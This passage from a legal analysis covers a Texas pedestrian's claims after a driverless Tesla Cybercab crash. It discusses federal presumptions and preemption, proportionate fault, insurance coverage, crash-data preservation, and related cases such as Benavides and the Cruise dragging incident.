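To hold Tesla liable for a violation, the pedestrian would have to show that the violation helped cause the crash. The missing pedal probably made no difference, because the car's owner was looking at a phone. If Tesla complied with a standard but receives no presumption, the jury can still treat compliance as evidence that the design was safe.

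A federal exemption might help Tesla more than its own certification does. Section 82.008(c) creates a separate presumption for products that a federal agency approved before sale after fully considering their risks and benefits. Self-certification involves no approval, but a company with an exemption could argue that NHTSA had approved its vehicle. That argument would be weaker in a case about bad driving, because NHTSA said it did not consider driving performance when it exempted Zoox.

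If a court applied the presumption, the pedestrian could rebut it by proving that the federal standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that Tesla withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment of their adequacy. In *Milburn*, the Supreme Court of Texas held that proving a design dangerous does not by itself prove the standard inadequate. The plaintiff generally has to examine how NHTSA weighed the risks, or show that new technology or evidence has since made the standard outdated. Justice Devine objected in dissent that this test effectively makes a rebuttable presumption conclusive. The test would be easier to meet for a driverless car than for a seat belt, because NHTSA acknowledges that many of its standards reflect the technology of the 1970s and 1980s.

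### Does federal law block the claim?

Federal law can also displace, or preempt, a state claim. Section 30103(b) bars state safety standards that differ from federal ones. That ban could apply to a jury verdict, because a manufacturer that loses may have to change its cars, as it would under a state standard. But section 30103(e), the saving clause, preserves common-law claims.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court read the two provisions together. Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda without an airbag. The Court agreed that the saving clause kept her claim outside the express ban, but held that a claim can still fail if it conflicts with the federal rule's purpose. Regulators had deliberately sought to introduce a mix of airbags and other restraints gradually. A duty to put airbags in every such car would have defeated that plan.

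*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited the argument. The standard at the time let Mazda install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in a minivan's inner rear seat, and a passenger wearing only a lap belt had died. The Court found that regulators had allowed lap belts mainly to save money, and that giving manufacturers a choice was not a significant objective of the rule. It therefore let the family's claim go ahead.

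The pedestrian's claim should easily survive a federal preemption defense. NHTSA has no standard for how an automated driving system treats people in crosswalks, so the claim wouldn't conflict with one. NHTSA's general policy of encouraging driverless cars, which Tesla might cite, is not a safety standard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a boat engine needed a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had studied the guards and decided not to require them.

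A claim that the Cybercab needed a brake pedal is also safe from preemption for now. The current standard requires a foot control, so a verdict that the car needed one would be consistent with it. If NHTSA adopts its brake proposal, Tesla could argue that the agency deliberately let manufacturers omit the pedal from later cars. Courts would then have to decide whether giving manufacturers that choice was an important objective, as in *Geier*, or whether NHTSA was just removing an unnecessary requirement. The answer may depend on how NHTSA explains the final rule.

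### Dividing the $1.2 million

Suppose the jury finds Tesla 80% responsible, the owner 10% and the pedestrian 10%. Texas law reduces the damages by the pedestrian's 10% share, or $120,000, leaving $1.08 million to recover.

A defendant in Texas normally pays only its own percentage of the damages. But section 33.013 makes a defendant that is more than 50% responsible jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can collect the entire recoverable amount from it. Although Tesla's share is $960,000, the pedestrian can demand all $1.08 million from Tesla without trying to collect from the owner.

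Even if Tesla pays everything, it can recover the owner's $120,000 share from the owner under section 33.015. A minimum insurance policy pays $30,000 for one injured person, so the owner would still owe $90,000. Tesla might have trouble collecting because Texas protects most homes and wages from this kind of debt, and suing its own customers would be bad publicity, but neither obstacle guarantees that the owner won't have to pay.

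The owner would do better to settle. If the owner's insurer pays the pedestrian its $30,000 limit to drop the claim against the owner, the court subtracts that sum, and Tesla can owe the remaining $1.05 million with no right to contribution from the owner. Texas insurers have a strong reason to accept such a settlement. Under the *Stowers* rule, from a 1929 case, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the policy limit may have to pay the whole judgment against its customer.

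Now suppose the pedestrian ran across the street against the signal while looking at a phone, and the jury assigns the pedestrian 55% of the responsibility. Section 33.001 bars anyone more than 50% responsible from recovering damages, so the pedestrian would recover none of the $1.2 million, even though Tesla and the owner were together 45% responsible.

| Tesla | Owner | Another driver | Pedestrian | Damages after the pedestrian's share | Most that Tesla can owe | Owner's own share |
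|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 | $120,000 |
| 45% | 5% | 40% | 10% | $1,080,000 | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% | $600,000 | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| 35% | 10% | 0% | 55% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the pedestrian is 50% at fault, they can still recover $600,000, but at 51% they would recover nothing. Tesla's lawyers would therefore work hard to prove that the pedestrian was distracted.

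They would also look for someone else to blame. In the second row of the table, another driver cut in front of the Cybercab and fled. A defendant can ask the jury to assign responsibility to an unknown person, called "John Doe" or "Jane Doe", whose crime helped cause the injury. If that person receives 40%, Tesla's share drops below half and it owes only its own $540,000. The pedestrian doesn't collect the missing driver's $480,000 unless the police find the driver and the driver can pay. In the airbag case, the jury put 45% on Kia and 55% on the other driver, so under the same rule the trial court reduced the award against Kia from $1,972,000 to $887,400. The supreme court later ordered a new trial for other reasons.

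These percentages apply only if the pedestrian proves a defect or negligence by Tesla. Otherwise, Tesla pays nothing, and the owner could be liable for the full recoverable amount, with perhaps $30,000 of insurance toward it.

### What insurance would pay

The minimum policy covers a quarter of the owner's share in the main example and 2.5% of the pedestrian's total loss. It is adequate only because Tesla can pay the rest. The Texas minimum was already too small for serious injuries caused by human drivers. Making a Cybercab owner the first source of payment is also odd, since the owner did none of the driving.

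Muller lists the division of liability between Tesla and the owner among the main questions Tesla has left unanswered. PYMNTS reports that insurers have begun to adapt their policies, with some pricing robotaxi coverage by the mile.

An ordinary auto policy covers the named owner for liability arising from owning, maintaining or using a car, which seems broad enough to include a claim about a dirty camera. But an insurer might refuse to issue the policy, or add an exclusion for cars without a human driver. A buyer should get written confirmation that the policy pays when the driving system is engaged and nobody is in the car. A limit of $100,000 per person would cover all but $20,000 of what the owner owes in the main example.

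A policy also pays for a lawyer, which may be worth more than the $30,000. Texas requires a manufacturer to reimburse an innocent seller for the cost of defending a product claim, but an ordinary owner is not a seller. Without a policy, an owner who did nothing wrong could still spend heavily on a legal defense.

The pedestrian may have insurance too. Texas insurers must include underinsured-motorist coverage in auto policies unless the policyholder rejects it in writing, and it generally also protects policyholders when they are on foot. This coverage would matter most if Tesla escaped liability or paid only a small share.

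### An injured owner, a borrowed car and a paid ride

**The owner is hurt.** If the Cybercab swerves into a pole and injures its owner, the owner can bring the same design claim against Tesla, but probably in arbitration. Tesla's contractual limits on damages should matter less than in a dispute over repairs, because a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable under section 2.719 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code.

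The federal presumption becomes a bigger threat to the owner's claim. *Kia* still helps the owner argue that the software steered badly. But if the owner argues that the seat belt or airbag should have protected them better, Tesla can point to detailed federal standards on those risks. NHTSA revised those standards in 2022 for cars without steering wheels. The claim could then fail, as Milburn's did.

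The owner's own carelessness can also reduce the damages, so an owner found 10% responsible for ignoring the camera messages would lose 10% of them. Texas juries can consider whether an injured person wore a seat belt, and Milburn's jury put 5% of the responsibility on her.

**A friend borrows the car.** If a friend is riding alone when the Cybercab hits the pedestrian, the friend is no more the driver than the owner was. The owner is not negligent merely for lending the car to a bad driver, since the friend will not be driving. Lending it without Tesla's permission would break the contract, but the breach by itself gives the pedestrian no claim against the owner. The breach might give the insurer a reason to dispute coverage.

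The friend can still be negligent in other ways, such as by opening the door in front of a cyclist. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger leaving one of its driverless cars did this. Such a case can involve both the passenger's carelessness and the company's choice of where to stop.

**Someone pays for the ride.** If Tesla had added the Cybercab to its taxi network and the car was carrying a paying passenger, at least $1 million of insurance would have to be in force. That would cover all but $80,000 of the recoverable $1.08 million. The owner's personal policy would probably not pay, because these policies usually exclude cars carrying people for a fee.

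The trial might also run differently because Texas's special rules for commercial vehicle lawsuits, in chapter 72 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, exclude a vehicle in personal use at the time of the collision. If the court splits a commercial case into two phases, the plaintiff can use evidence of a regulatory breach in the first phase only if, among other conditions, the evidence tends to show that the breach was a proximate cause, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 72.053*. Jurors might therefore decide who caused a taxi crash without hearing that the car lacked a brake pedal.

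An owner using the car for paid deliveries without permission could be in the worst position, with a personal insurer that refuses to pay and no commercial policy.

### Crash reports and the car's data

A driver who injures someone in Texas must stop, give identifying and insurance details, help the injured person and notify the police. After a Cybercab crash, SB 2807 assigns these duties to "the automated motor vehicle", to a person acting on its behalf, or to any human driver. An owner riding in the Cybercab is not a human driver under the statute, because the owner controls none of the driving. The car can stop and place a call, and Tesla's support staff could notify the police from an office, but neither can give first aid. An owner who is in the car should call 911 and help, whatever the statute requires.

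NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. Under the 2025 version of its order, a company has five days to report a crash in which a vehicle using such a system hits a pedestrian. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, so Tesla would file the report, not the private owner. These reports help identify patterns, but Tesla has often withheld its description of what happened as confidential.

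*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in about two months of service. The count alone doesn't show that the Cybercab is dangerous, because a car stopped at a red light can be hit from behind, and calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven.

The pedestrian's lawyer would want the Cybercab's records more than any government report. A standard event data recorder stores speed and braking for a few seconds before a crash, which would show that the car braked late but not why. To find out why, the lawyer would need the camera video, the software version, the log of what the system detected, and the record of the camera messages.

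The pedestrian can get the data on the car's recording device with the owner's consent or a court order, and can demand the records on Tesla's servers once the lawsuit begins. The pedestrian would be wise to write to Tesla within days of the crash and ask it to preserve everything, because Texas gives most injured people two years to sue, and by then Tesla may have replaced the software several times and deleted routine data.

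In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

### What earlier cases suggest

The *Benavides* crash happened on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

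In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending later that month.

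The verdict is good evidence that a jury will blame Tesla for a crash even when a human was plainly careless. It is weaker evidence about the size of a Cybercab award in Texas, where a jury must be unanimous to award punitive damages. In most cases, state law also caps punitive damages at twice the economic damages plus up to $750,000 of the noneconomic damages. If the pedestrian had $700,000 in economic damages and $500,000 in noneconomic damages, the cap would be $1.9 million.

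Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally the driver and had to watch the road. The parties in such cases mostly argue about whether the driver misused the system and whether Tesla encouraged people to trust it too much. A Cybercab has no human driver to share the blame, so the 67% that the Miami jury did not assign to Tesla would have to go to someone else or, more likely, to Tesla. That makes it much easier for the pedestrian to show that Tesla was more than 50% responsible, in which case it can owe all the damages under Texas law. But the pedestrian gains little from proving that Tesla exaggerated what its software could do, since the owner of a Cybercab has no way to supervise it.

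Tesla has settled most other cases of this kind. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S using Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour, killing the Tesla's driver, Genesis Mendoza. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had allowed part of the fraud claim to continue. The article also mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian killed by a Tesla using Full Self-Driving. That case seems closest to the Austin example, but the car still had a driver, and a settlement sets no precedent.

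Claims over cars with no driver have also tended to settle privately. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. It later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

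The taxi dragged her while trying to reach a safer place to stop, which Texas requires every automated vehicle to be able to do. A jury could have decided whether the software was defective, how much blame belonged to the driver who fled, and what Cruise's staff should have noticed on their screens. Because Cruise settled, no jury decided these questions, and a Texas court hearing the first Cybercab case would have little to follow.
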